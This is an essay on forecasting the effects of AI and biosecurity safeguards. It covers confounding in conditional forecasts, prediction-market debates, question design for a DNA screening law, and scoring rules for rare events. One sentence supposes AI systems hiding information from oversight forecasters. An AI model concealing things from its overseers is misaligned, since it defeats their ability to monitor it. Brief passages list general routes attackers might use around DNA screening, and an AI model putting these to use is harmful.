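Companies differ from one another just as governments do. DNA synthesis firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to develop voluntary safeguards, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* recounts. A firm that volunteers to screen its customers presumably also trains its staff and answers calls from the police, so comparing the risk from firms that screen with the risk from firms that do not will make screening look better than it is. An attacker can also go elsewhere. According to the Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, red teams (testers who pose as attackers) have shown that a determined person can get hazardous sequences by ordering from suppliers that screen badly or not at all, and roughly 80% of suppliers would have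 to screen before the risk fell meaningfully. So even from a perfect estimate of what screening does at one careful firm, forecasters could not infer much about its effect on worldwide risk, or about the effect of a law that reached the careless firms.

A company's decision to omit a safeguard can also raise or lower a risk forecast for reasons unrelated to how well the safeguard works. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes that regulators use AI models to forecast disasters from inside the leading AI companies. In one sample question, the forecaster assumes that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 to the public before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards, and estimates the chance of an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029. OpenAI might do this because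 it has become reckless, which would raise the forecast because its other precautions would probably be poor too. Or it might do this because its tests found that the model doesn't help anyone make a weapon, which would lower the forecast.

### The same dispute over prediction markets

People who study prediction markets have argued about this problem for more than twenty years. In a conditional prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if some outcome occurs, and the exchange refunds everyone if the stated condition fails. The price is roughly the conditional probability of the outcome. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that governments run two such markets for every policy, one assuming that they adopt it and one assuming that they don't, and choose the option with the better predicted outcome. Under this system, which he calls futarchy, the difference between conditional and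 interventional probability would matter in practice because a government would act directly on the prices.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, observed that conditional markets reveal traders' beliefs about correlations, which still have to be separated from causes. One example in their chapter of *Information Markets* (2006), edited by Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock, comes from the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people bet real money on elections. On 29 January 2004, prices there implied that the Democrats would win 55% of the two-party vote if they nominated John Edwards and 50% if they nominated John Kerry. This difference does not show that choosing Edwards would have won the party more votes. The market gave him only a 15% chance of the nomination, and he could hardly have come from so far behind without a brilliant campaign or a swing in public mood, either of which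 would also have helped him in November. The 55% applies to an Edwards who won the nomination that way, and would not apply to one the party picked because of the market.

In their other example, the effect itself could be estimated. During 2004, the American stock market and the price of a contract on President Bush's re-election rose and fell together, and several commentators concluded that his re-election would raise share prices by about 20%. But bad economic news hurt both share prices and Bush's chances. On election night, leaked exit polls wrongly suggested that Kerry would win, and the vote count then reversed that impression, so Bush's chances fell and rose again within a few hours for reasons unrelated to the economy. Share prices moved with them, but by amounts that imply an effect of only 2.5% to 4%, which means the correlation had overstated the effect by a factor of five to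 eight.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggested looking for such accidents by asking traders about an event that would affect the outcome only by changing the decision. In the screening example, suppose a hostile committee chairman might retire through illness, which would raise the chance of adoption by 10 points under either kind of government. The overall risk would then fall from 0.93% to 0.91%. Dividing this 0.02-point fall by the 0.1 rise in the chance of adoption gives 0.2 points, which is the true effect. The method is probably useless for catastrophes, since nobody can forecast a difference of 0.02 points. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also warned that small errors in estimating how much the event shifts the decision produce large errors in the estimated effect.

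*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives an example in which no one has hidden knowledge. Everyone knows that there are seven equally likely futures. In four, Kim Jong-un stays in power in North Korea, and in two of those four he launches a nuclear attack on the United States whoever is president. In the other three, rebels overthrow him and there is no attack. Hillary Clinton wins the presidency in two of the four futures where Kim stays and in one of the three where he falls. Jeb Bush wins in the other four futures. An attack happens in one of Clinton's three victories and one of Bush's four, so market prices imply a 1/3 chance of attack if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins. But if someone installed either candidate, the chance would be 2/7, so voters who elected Bush because of the market prices would not reduce the risk.

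A commenter objected that the confounding disappears if people learn Kim's fate before they vote, since they could then compare the candidates given what had happened to him. Anders_H answered that traders bet earlier, before the news that will influence both the election and the danger. He considered running a separate market for every combination of confounder values, but rejected the idea because each added confounder multiplies the number of markets and people would disagree about which confounders to include.

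When dynomight took up the argument in 2022, a play-money market gave an 18% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over any part of Ukraine, and implied a 5.4% chance if it didn't. Dynomight thought the difference was probably due to the risk of NATO and Russian aircraft clashing. But the prices would be the same if a no-fly zone were harmless in itself and declaring one merely revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive and would take other risks. This is the reverse of the competent government example, and the same problem easily arises with AI, where outsiders know little about how the people in charge would behave in a crisis.

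### Hanson's reply

Hanson, who named the bias "decision selection bias", accepts that it exists but doubts that it often matters. His 2002 talk *Conditional Markets* has a slide headed "Problem seems uncommon". In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the people who decide use information that the prices lack, so the information must arrive after the price is set and before the decision is made. Deciders can avoid this by trading in the market themselves, announcing when they will decide, and using the prices from just before that moment. Both sides agree that making decisions at random would also remove the bias.

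The screening example supports his point in principle. If we tell the forecasters that the government is competent, their forecasts become 0.4% with screening and 0.5% without, a cut of 20%, because they no longer learn anything about the government from whether it adopts screening. But this works only if they are very sure. If they are 90% confident that the government is competent, the forecasts are 0.42% with screening and 0.81% without, an apparent cut of 48%, because a failure to adopt would surprise them and make them doubt the government. At 99% confidence the apparent cut is still 25%.

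The example also shows that Hanson's condition covers more than secret knowledge. An incompetent government may know nothing that forecasters don't, but forecasters don't fully know the government itself, and they learn more about it from its decision. For the reply to work, deciders must hold no private evidence about the danger, and forecasters must know the deciders' character well enough to learn nothing about the danger from the decision itself.

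A play-money experiment tested part of this. Dynomight had imagined two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders bet on both, and someone reveals the truth about B a day before the market closes. The organiser then flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Based on what people know at the start, A is slightly more likely to land heads. But a bet on B is almost free of risk, because if B turns out to always land tails, its price collapses and everyone gets their money back. Bolton Bailey set up this market on the forecasting site Manifold, as *Manifold Becomes a Battleground for a Long-Standing Debate* also reports, and traders bid B far above A.

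Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that this is the sequence to avoid, and that the market's prices were right by the time it closed. Dynomight then proposed a variant in which each day there is a small chance that the market closes immediately and an equal chance that someone reveals coin B, so the market may close before the information arrives. Under those rules, a fair price for B is about 74 cents, well above its 59% chance of heads and higher than the price of coin A, so if the market closed early, the worse coin would be flipped. Hanson agrees that the price is biased and would fix this by holding a new market at each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options.

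*Futarchy is Parasitic on What It Tries to Govern* (2026) argues that no such arrangement is enough. Its example is an economic rescue package that would do some good. Traders know that the market will approve the package only if enough of them fear a crisis, so approval would suggest that a crisis is likely. This lowers the price of the "approved" contract, and the market may reject a useful policy. The problem arises even without an outsider who has secret knowledge, because the traders together know more than any one of them. An emergency restriction on AI would face the same problem. The argument seems sound for a market that decides policy and whose traders hold scattered private information, but it applies much less to a non-binding survey of experts.

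As the essay acknowledges, there is little evidence from practice. Its best example is an internal market at Ford, where employees traded on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them. Traders priced weak features far too high, perhaps because they assumed that any feature worth testing had some merit. The researchers who studied the market gave a more mundane explanation, that Ford may have cancelled the contracts on features it never showed to customers.

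### When the reply holds for AI policy

Even where Hanson is right about markets, there is reason to worry more than he does, because a bias too small to change which option ranks higher can still make an estimate badly wrong. His example of failure is a market that recommends the wrong option. The bias does no harm to someone who only has to choose between screening and no screening, since 57% and 20% lead to the same choice. But someone who wants to know how much risk screening removes, and whether that justifies its cost, gets an answer nearly three times too large.

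His condition is most nearly met when a decision is near, public and based on evidence everyone can read. If a legislature will vote next month on DNA screening, forecasters already know which government is in power and what attacks have occurred, so they would learn little about the danger from a narrow vote either way. The difference between their forecasts with and without the law should then be close to the law's effect, even if the risk they are forecasting is years away.

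It fails for most decisions that companies make about their own models, because the company has seen test results that outsiders have not. It may fail for governments that act on secret intelligence. It also fails for questions about distant years, which are the ones researchers usually ask. The biorisk study concerned 2028, so forecasters who imagined governments passing a screening law before then had to allow for what those governments might learn in the meantime, even if the governments knew no more than the forecasters did when they answered.

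Inside access would narrow this gap for safeguards that companies choose. Abaluck's forecasting models would have read-only access to code, training runs and research notes at every leading AI company, so they would see much of what a company saw before it chose its safeguards. He proposes this as a trigger for regulation rather than as a way to reduce confounding, and he worries that companies or their AI systems might hide things from the forecasters. He also grants that forecasts of how a given regulation would change the risk matter more for decisions than the conditional forecasts he recommends. He recommends conditional forecasts anyway because forecasts of a regulation's effect would depend heavily on its details. In his view, conditional forecasts can show that regulators need to act, but not which action to take.

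## Writing the question so that it asks for the effect

A researcher can meet Abaluck's worry about a regulation's details by writing them into the question.

A researcher might ask how likely a major AI-enabled epidemic is if governments require DNA synthesis screening. Two experts with identical beliefs could give very different answers, because the wording leaves open which governments, what kind of screening, how large an epidemic, and what to compare the answer with. It also leaves open whether to treat the law as evidence about the world or as a change someone makes to it. The researcher can fix these ambiguities one at a time.

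### Specify the safeguard

A forecaster needs to know who must do what, by when, and with what enforcement. The names of safeguards are less definite than they sound. "AI companies adopt anti-jailbreak measures" could describe a company that only trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, or one that adds a second AI system to block suspicious conversations and checks the identity of anyone asking about pathogens. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), developers generally combine several layers of protection, and how well each works may vary with the model and how the company releases it. The abstract of the Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk study shortens closed weights and protection against jailbreaking to "LLM safeguards", a term that could cover many other measures.

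Vague wording can greatly distort a median. Suppose 41 experts all agree that light protections would cut a risk by 10% and heavy ones by 60%. If 21 of them think the question means light protections and the other 20 think it means heavy ones, the median answer is a 10% cut. If one of those 21 reads it as heavy protections instead, the median becomes 60%, although nobody's view of the risk has changed.

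A question about screening can take most of its details from the Belfer Center's proposed rule, which covers orders longer than 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), including those from private companies. Sellers would have to verify their customers and report any who fail the check. The researcher still has to add a country, a start date and a means of enforcement.

Enforcement contains a trap. It is tempting to write that sellers comply, for instance that testers posing as criminals fail in 90% of their attempts to buy dangerous sequences. But a legislator can't vote for compliance. She can vote for inspections and fines, and a forecast that assumes compliance leaves out the chance that the inspections and fines don't work. Assuming compliance also lets confounding back in, because a country where nearly every seller obeys probably has a competent government. It is safer to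 stipulate only what the decision-maker decides and leave the results to the forecaster. (A researcher who wants to know the most that screening could achieve may assume full compliance, as long as she reports the answer as a ceiling.)

Abaluck has a point that each detail added to the question also makes the answer apply to fewer versions of the law. Bills change in committee, and nobody can rerun a survey after each amendment. A reasonable compromise is to ask about two or three versions, from weak to strong. If the forecasts barely differ, the details matter less than he fears, and if they differ a lot, the legislator learns which clauses to fight for.

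### Choose the comparison

A reduction has to start from something. The candidates are a world without the safeguard, present practice, and the unconditional forecast.

A world without any screening is hard to picture, because some sellers have screened orders voluntarily for years. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes current screening, in which sellers check orders against lists, as uneven. A forecaster who takes "no screening law" to mean "no screening" will imagine a much more dangerous world than one who expects sellers to keep screening as they do now, and will count the benefit of that voluntary screening as an effect of the law.

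In the nuclear survey, Williams and colleagues compared each participant's forecast under a policy with their unconditional forecast. That probably did little harm, because the median expert gave none of the six general policies more than a 20% chance of adoption, so the unconditional forecast was close to a forecast without the policy. A screening law with support in both parties is more likely to pass, so the unconditional forecast would already include more of its benefit. It is simpler to ask for forecasts both with and without the policy. *Metaculus Introduces Conditional Continuous Questions* describes a form with "IF YES" and "IF NO" buttons, where forecasters fill in both branches.

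For a legislator, the useful comparison is with present practice, but practice will change before 2030. It is better to stipulate only that the bill fails, and to let forecasters allow for a later law. The answer is then the effect of passing this bill now rather than leaving the matter to later Congresses, which is what her vote decides. If a later law is very likely, the effect will be small, as it should be. Stipulating instead that Congress passes no similar law before 2031 would distort the comparison. If years go by without a law, there has probably been no near miss to prompt one, so forecasters would judge the world without the law to be safer.

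### Fix the outcome, the date and the threshold

Abaluck's proposal includes a template for this. He wants each forecast to be as specific as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi, two prediction markets where money changes hands according to the wording, and he lists five components that every forecast must fix:

| Component | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Conditioning event | OpenAI gives general access to GPT-7 through its programming interface before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
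| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Date | By 1 June 2029 |
| Place and population | Anywhere in the world; human deaths |
| Causal role of the model | Access to GPT-7 is a "but-for" cause, without which the incident would not have happened, or a substantial contributing factor |

Even in this example the condition is ambiguous, because Abaluck explains "enhanced biosecurity safeguards" only by examples: training the model to refuse, checking customers who ask high-risk biology questions, and tiered access. If OpenAI released GPT-7 with two of the three, it would be unclear whether the condition held.

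When a question is meant to measure a safeguard, requiring that a particular model, or AI at all, contributed to the outcome can misstate the safeguard's effect. Suppose that strong protections on GPT-7 lead a would-be attacker to use an open-weight model instead, and the attack succeeds. If the question counts only epidemics that GPT-7 helped cause, the protections will appear to have prevented one that still happened. A screening law would also stop some attackers who never used AI, and a question limited to AI-assisted attacks would miss that benefit. In both cases the better outcome to ask about is an epidemic by any route, with AI's part as a separate question for those who need it. The biorisk study's outcome, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, has this form.

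That outcome still needs dates. If the law takes effect in 2028 and the outcome is measured the same year, the law has little time to work. An epidemic that begins in December 2030 may pass 100,000 deaths only in 2031, so the question must specify both when the epidemic has to start and how long deaths are counted. Someone also has to decide whether people caused the epidemic. Scientists still disagree about how Covid-19 began, so a question that says only "human-caused" could stay unresolved for years. Williams and colleagues left ambiguous cases on their shorter-range questions to a panel of experts.

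Thresholds can also turn fears that seem too broad to forecast into specific questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) turned AI experts' concerns into 75 questions that a judge could resolve. For the fear that AI systems will take control of people's lives away from them, it listed events, any one of which would count. One was AI systems freezing assets that affect at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

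### Ask for the causal reading

A question can be precise on every point covered so far and still mislead. FutureSearch, which makes AI forecasting tools, opens *Introducing Decision Forecasts* with an example in which it used the AI model Claude Opus 5 to forecast an AI-caused event that does more than $1 billion in damage. The model put the chance at about 62% if Congress legislated a pause in training leading AI models before the end of 2026, and about 8% if it didn't. It gave the pause itself a 1.5% chance. It reasoned that only a shock could change the minds of the president and Congress within weeks, so if a pause happened, something had almost certainly gone badly wrong. FutureSearch thinks the model reasoned well but was asked the wrong question.

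The simplest remedy is an instruction to ignore what the safeguard's adoption would reveal, like the one Williams and colleagues gave their participants, but it is less clear whether people can follow it. The most relevant experiments come from political science. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, gave 3,080 Americans a story about a country that was building nuclear weapons. They randomly told some respondents that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. Then they asked what the country's region, wealth, main religion, oil reserves, trade with the United States and other features had been ten years earlier. Respondents who heard "democracy" pictured a richer, more Christian country with closer American ties, and the two groups differed on all ten features by more than chance would explain.

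Some respondents had also read that the story was general and not about any country in the news, but they drew the same inferences. That instruction was vaguer than "ignore what adoption reveals", so a more specific one might still work. The respondents were also members of the public recruited online for a short survey, whereas the median participant in the nuclear survey reported nine hours of work. Still, relying on one sentence of instruction would be unwise.

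Researchers can instead list the facts that forecasters should hold fixed. When Dafoe and colleagues specified the country's alliances, trade and military strength, respondents made weaker inferences about those features and closely related ones, such as joint military exercises, but they still inferred its religion and region from whether it was described as a democracy. A listed fact can also strengthen other inferences. Dafoe and colleagues point out that setting the story in the Middle East would make respondents more likely to infer "mostly Muslim" from "not a democracy", because the two are more closely linked there than in the world as a whole. Likewise, in the pause example, a forecaster who believes more firmly that the government opposes regulation has to imagine a bigger shock behind a new law. A list can also fix too much. For example, holding the number of attempted attacks constant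 excludes any deterrent effect of the law from the estimate.

A third version of the story, which left the outcome to chance, worked best. The country was a fragile democracy where only the president kept the army from seizing power, and a disgruntled officer shot at the president. For half the respondents, the bullet hit the president's head and the army took over. For the other half, it hit the shoulder and democracy survived. The country's wealth and religion could not affect where the bullet hit, so the result gave respondents no information about either. Differences between the groups shrank on most features, including ones that the list had specified.

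A lottery works the same way, because if a coin toss decides whether a country adopts screening, its adoption is no evidence about its government. But in another experiment, respondents imagined that their employer gave out free childcare places by lottery, and those who imagined winning still had a somewhat different picture of the firm from those who imagined losing. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that the losers inferred there were few places and the winners inferred there were many, so the question should state the odds.

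A lottery is a far-fetched way to decide whether a law passes, but a close vote is realistic. For example, the bill might need one more vote, from a senator who either arrives in time or gets stuck in a snowstorm. This makes the comparison cleaner but narrower, because a law that barely passes may have weaker enforcement than a popular one. Dafoe and colleagues had a similar worry, that a leader who survives a shooting attracts sympathy, so they wrote a reversed version in which the target was a dictator whose death brought democracy. The estimated effect was similar. A researcher could likewise give half the forecasters a version in which the snowstorm delays an opponent and the bill passes.

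The remaining technique is to set the adoption date close to the present. Participants in the nuclear survey forecast each policy's effect as if work to implement it would begin immediately. That leaves no time for news to arrive between the forecast and the decision, which meets Hanson's condition. FutureSearch's causal forecasts use the same idea. They assume that one specific person will decide soon, that this person has supplied the background, and that the choice is hard to undo. FutureSearch says the reasoning it has seen suggests that this works, but it reports no experiment and acknowledges that it has not fixed the pause example. An early date doesn't help much there, because the suddenness of the pause is what led the model to consider a shock.

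A question about a screening law can combine these techniques, with the close vote, an early date and a one-sentence instruction in a single paragraph. To check whether forecasters have followed the instruction, the researcher can add what Dafoe and colleagues call a placebo test, a question about something the law cannot have affected, such as the chance that police foiled a biological plot in the year before the vote. If a forecaster's answer depends on whether the bill passed, she is still treating its passage as evidence about the world. The institute's panel accidentally ran such a test when its experts gave different figures for 2026 cybercrime depending on how fast AI would progress by 2030.

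One objection is that a forecaster who follows such instructions is no longer forecasting. In *Forecasting the way I think about it*, Molly Hickman, who works at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that participants in its projects did take account of what a policy's adoption implied about the world. Yet Hickman argues that "hold all else equal" is a poor solution, because a world where only one policy changes can never come about, and nobody can score a forecast about it. The first problem arises only if "all else" includes the law's consequences. In the snowstorm version, both worlds are possible, and each unfolds freely after the vote. The second problem remains, because the Senate will not in fact decide by snowstorm.

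### Get both readings from the same person

Hickman also wants a way to measure how much of a forecast comes from what a policy reveals and how much from what it causes. One way is to ask the same forecaster both the plain conditional question and the causal one, in either order.

A forecaster with the beliefs in the earlier example about competent governments would give plain answers that imply a relative risk of 0.43 and causal answers that imply 0.8. By the earlier rule, dividing the first by the second gives 0.54, so she must believe that countries that adopt screening would be about 46% safer than the others even without it. A critic who thinks that figure is too high can dispute it separately from her estimate of screening's effect.

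The nuclear survey came close to this design. In the spring of 2024 participants gave plain conditional forecasts for a list of events, and in the summer they gave causal forecasts for a list of policies. At least one measure, a US promise never to use nuclear weapons first, was on both lists, though only participants who chose the China–US topic gave a causal forecast for it. This measure is unlikely to be a good test case, because most participants in the first round thought it would leave the risk unchanged.

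The plain conditional answers can also be checked for arithmetic errors, because the unconditional forecast has to lie between them. Williams and colleagues dropped answers that broke this rule or contradicted the participant's written reasons. They removed fewer than 5% of forecasts, but a third of participants had at least one removed. Causal answers don't have to follow this rule. If a law helps in the countries that adopt it and would do harm in those that don't, the actual risk can be lower than the risk with the law everywhere or with the law nowhere. Researchers who apply the check to causal answers could therefore exclude people who reasoned correctly.

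When forecasters answer both versions of the question, some will repeat their first answer to seem consistent, and others will invent a gap because they think the researcher expects one. Randomizing the order will show whether it affects the answers. When a forecaster gives the same answer to both versions, the researcher should read the written reasons, since the forecaster may have seen no confounding or may not have understood the difference. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* avoids the confusion by offering one tool for how the world turns out and another for choices the user controls, but this doesn't show how far apart the two answers are.

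### Decide which later responses count

People will react to a safeguard. If a DNA seller refuses an attacker's order, the attacker may buy a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory, order fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides and join them, or find a careless seller abroad. AI companies may relax their own protections because they expect DNA sellers to catch attackers.

The reactions can change the answer more than the safeguard's technical quality does. Suppose the risk without the law is 1%, and screening would stop half the attackers who would otherwise succeed. If nobody reacts, the risk falls to 0.5%. If a third of the stopped attackers find another route, the risk is about 0.67%. If AI companies then relax their protections and a fifth more attackers succeed as a result, the risk is 0.8%. So a forecaster could honestly report a cut of 50%, 33% or 20%, depending on which reactions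 she thought she should include.

FutureSearch's standard instruction is to count every downstream consequence and not to hold other people's behaviour fixed, since others may offset the decision or amplify it. This is right for a legislator, because she will get the reactions along with the law. Measures that merely share a bill with it, like the audits in the earlier example, are not reactions. An engineer choosing between two screening programs may only want to know which one catches more dangerous orders, and for her the 50% is the relevant figure. FutureSearch concluded from its work on grants that a donation has no single causal effect, and that it is legitimate to ask about either a grant's direct effect or its effect once other funders follow.

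### The rewritten question

With these choices made, the vague question about screening could read as follows:

> In March 2027 the US Senate holds its final vote on a bill about synthetic DNA and RNA. The House has passed the bill, the president has promised to sign it, and it needs one more vote, from a senator who supports it. In World A she arrives in time and the bill becomes law. In World B a snowstorm strands her and the bill fails. The two worlds are identical until the storm, which was as likely to strand her as not. The law takes effect on 1 January 2028. It requires any company that sells synthetic DNA or RNA to customers in the United States, including foreign companies, to check every order longer than 50 nucleotides for dangerous sequences, verify the customer, and report customers who fail the check. Federal inspectors visit each company once a year and can fine it up to 5%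 of its annual sales. In World B, the rules in force before the vote continue unless a later law changes them. For each world, what is the probability that a human-caused epidemic begins anywhere in the world during 2030 and kills more than 100,000 people within two years? Deliberate releases and laboratory accidents both count, whether or not AI played a part. If the cause is in dispute, a panel of five epidemiologists will decide by majority which cause is most likely. Include everything that follows from the bill's passage or failure, such as attackers changing their methods, AI companies changing their protections, and later laws, but do not treat the bill's passage or failure as evidence about the government or the threat. Now suppose that, instead of the storm scenario, you learn only that a law with these terms took effect on 1 January 2028, or that none did. What is the probability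 of such an epidemic in each case? How likely is such a law to take effect by that date?

A legislator who wants to know about a ban on open weights or a treaty that binds every major economy would need a new question for each. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people to produce their 75 questions. They name this labour as the method's main limitation and suggest writing only one or two questions per interview. Forecasters will also answer only so many questions. The screening question already requires four probabilities about epidemics and one about adoption, and asking about three versions of the law would triple that, not counting written reasons.

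## Rewarding honest answers when few questions ever resolve

A forecaster who takes the screening question seriously might spend a day on its five probabilities. Tournament organisers usually pay for accuracy to encourage forecasters to do this work and report what they believe. This works well for questions about elections and oil prices, but when the question is about a catastrophe under a safeguard that may never become law, the expected reward for honesty is almost nothing.

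### What the Brier score pays for honesty

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who says 70% gets 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster can't improve her expected score by reporting something other than her true belief. It is also strictly proper, because any other report makes her expected score worse. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) explain in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that strictness matters because a flat fee of $5 is also proper but gives nobody a reason to be accurate.

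If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *r*, then

expected score = *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *r*)²

A forecaster can't change the *p*(1 − *p*) term in her expected Brier score, where *p* is the probability she believes. The (*p* − *r*)² term is the penalty for reporting *r* instead, and on ordinary questions it is large enough to notice. Someone who believes 50% and reports 60% loses 0.01 in expectation.

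An expert might think the risk of an epidemic would be 1.25% even with the biorisk study's safeguards in place, but report the study's median of 0.4% because she still wants governments to adopt the safeguards.

| Outcome | Her chance of it | Score for 1.25% | Score for 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 1.25% | 0.97516 | 0.99202 |
| No epidemic | 98.75% | 0.00016 | 0.00002 |
| Expected score | | 0.01234 | 0.01242 |

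The lie worsens her expected score by 0.0085 squared, or about 0.00007, which is less than a hundredth of the effect of the 60% answer. The organiser can score the forecast only if governments adopt the safeguards, so if the chance of that is 15%, the expected effect falls to about 0.00001. Going by the adoption forecasts in the nuclear survey, 15% is not a pessimistic assumption. When the organiser does score the question, she will do better than an honest forecaster with the same beliefs 98.75% of the time.

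If an organiser pays $1,000 per point of Brier score, the expert's expected penalty for lying is one cent. To raise it to $100, the organiser would have to pay about $9 million per point, and an honest forecaster would then lose about $9 million if the epidemic came. If the expert would give $1,000 of her own money to see the law pass, and thinks a low forecast raises its chances by one in 10,000, lying is worth ten cents to her, ten times the one-cent penalty. The incentive to work hard is just as weak. An honest expert who could move her forecast from 0.4% to 1.25% by reading for a day would expect to earn one cent for it.

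The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, helps somewhat. It depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is sensitive to the ratio between 1.25% and 0.4% as well as the gap. Under it, the same lie lowers the expected score by 0.0058, which is 28% of the loss from saying 60% instead of 50%, compared with 0.7% under the Brier score. Organisers who must score rare events should probably prefer the logarithmic score. But the liar still scores better whenever there is no epidemic, and a forecaster who says 0% faces an infinite loss if there is one, so organisers need to set a minimum probability.

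According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 separate questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. But with risks near 1%, only about one in 100 catastrophe questions would resolve yes, and we can't learn much about skill from one event.

A bigger prize would not be enough either, because it would reward the wrong answer. The plain conditional question is resolved by what happens after governments choose the safeguard for their own reasons, so the forecast that earns the most includes the confounding from those reasons. The snowstorm question is about the safeguard's effect, but it never resolves.

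### When the forecast sways the decision

A forecaster who doesn't care which policy is chosen can still have a reason to lie. Chen and colleagues imagine a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The company will choose the option with the better final forecast, pay an expert for improving the forecast on that option, and cancel payments on the other. The expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If she says so, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved that forecast. If she reports her true estimate for solar but claims that wind is certain to fail, the company picks solar, which she thinks is the worse investment, and pays her for correcting the solar forecast.

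The same could happen with two rival AI bills. A forecaster who knows something others don't about one of them gets paid for it only if the legislature passes that bill.

*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) works out which payments are proper when the forecasts drive the choice. It starts from Othman and Sandholm's result that no payment scheme is strictly proper if the decision-maker picks an option by a fixed rule with no element of chance. She can at best get honest forecasts about the option she takes. That might satisfy a company with one investment to make, but estimating a safeguard's effect means taking the difference between two forecasts, and one of them would always go unrewarded.

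The 2014 paper by Chen and colleagues proves that, in a market with several experts, every option must have some chance of selection. Suppose that, after some final forecast, a company would never choose wind. Two experts who disagree only about wind then expect the same payment for any given report, so the same report is best for both, yet it can match only one expert's beliefs. Giving every option some chance and dividing each score by the chance of the option chosen solves this problem. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If any question might be marked, and the assistant gives more weight to those less likely to be marked, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

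For safeguards, the division solves only part of the problem. If a legislature announced that it would adopt a law with a probability of exactly 15%, dividing by 0.15 would raise the expected penalty for the lie from 0.00001 back to 0.00007, which is still tiny because the epidemic is rare. Real adoption probabilities are also guesses about politics, so the organiser wouldn't know what to divide by.

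Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, study forecasts that change what they predict. For example, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases may lead governments to impose distancing, which makes the forecast wrong. Making separate forecasts of cases with and without distancing solves this problem, as long as the forecast affects cases only through the decision to distance. But Boeken et al. prove that even then, ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to elicit correct forecasts.

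### Letting a lottery settle the bets

Some participants in the debate over decision markets propose letting a coin toss make the decision in 0.1% of cases and settling bets only on those cases. In the other 99.9%, the organiser cancels every bet and the decision-maker chooses as she likes. Because the coin toss removes confounding, traders would be forecasting the safeguard's true effect.

Hanson, whose views on the bias appear in *Decision Selection Bias*, has suggested a less harmful lottery, which would randomly reject about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. Occasionally skipping a good policy does less harm than occasionally adopting a bad one. In the earlier example of 10,000 countries, 5,000 want screening, and the lottery would stop 250 of them. The risk would be 0.70% in those 250 and 0.56% in the countries that went ahead, which gives the true 20% cut. But this works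 only if bets on "no screening" settle on the random rejections alone. If they settle on every country without screening, the 250 are pooled with the 5,000 that never wanted it, the risk without screening comes out at 1.27%, and screening still seems to cut the risk by 56%.

Small lotteries also expose honest forecasters to very large losses. With a 0.1% lottery, the chance that a coin toss picks the law is 0.05%, so the organiser must multiply scores by 2,000 to keep the incentive the same. If the toss picked the law and an epidemic followed, the honest forecaster who said 1.25% would lose about 1,950 points. At $1,000 per point that is nearly $2 million, while lying would still cost only seven cents on average. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) turns the same scheme into tradable contracts. Traders pay up front and get no refund if the decision-maker picks another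 option, and a winning contract pays $1 divided by the chance of the option chosen. A winning contract on the law in the example would pay $2,000, and contracts with such long odds would attract gamblers more than epidemiologists.

The essay *Futarchy is Parasitic on What It Tries to Govern* objects that a lottery recovers causal estimates only by cutting the link between prices and decisions, and that the wealthy could then buy policies. The objection makes sense for a market whose results a government must follow. If the organiser cancels nearly all bets and doesn't scale up the rest, pushing a price towards one's favourite policy costs almost nothing.

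The decisive objection is that no legislature will pass or reject an AI law by coin toss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a promise to risk taking a bad option may not be credible, and a promise to remove the biosecurity protections from a capable model at random would be reckless. Lotteries are acceptable where a shortage forces somebody to choose anyway. For example, a regulator with enough inspectors for only half the DNA sellers in the first year could choose which to inspect at random. Forecasters could then predict how many test orders for dangerous sequences would get past the inspected sellers and how many would get past the others. Someone who believed an order had a 30% chance of getting through but reported 10% would lose 0.04 in expected score on each order, more than 500 times the loss from the lie about epidemics. The results would arrive within a year.

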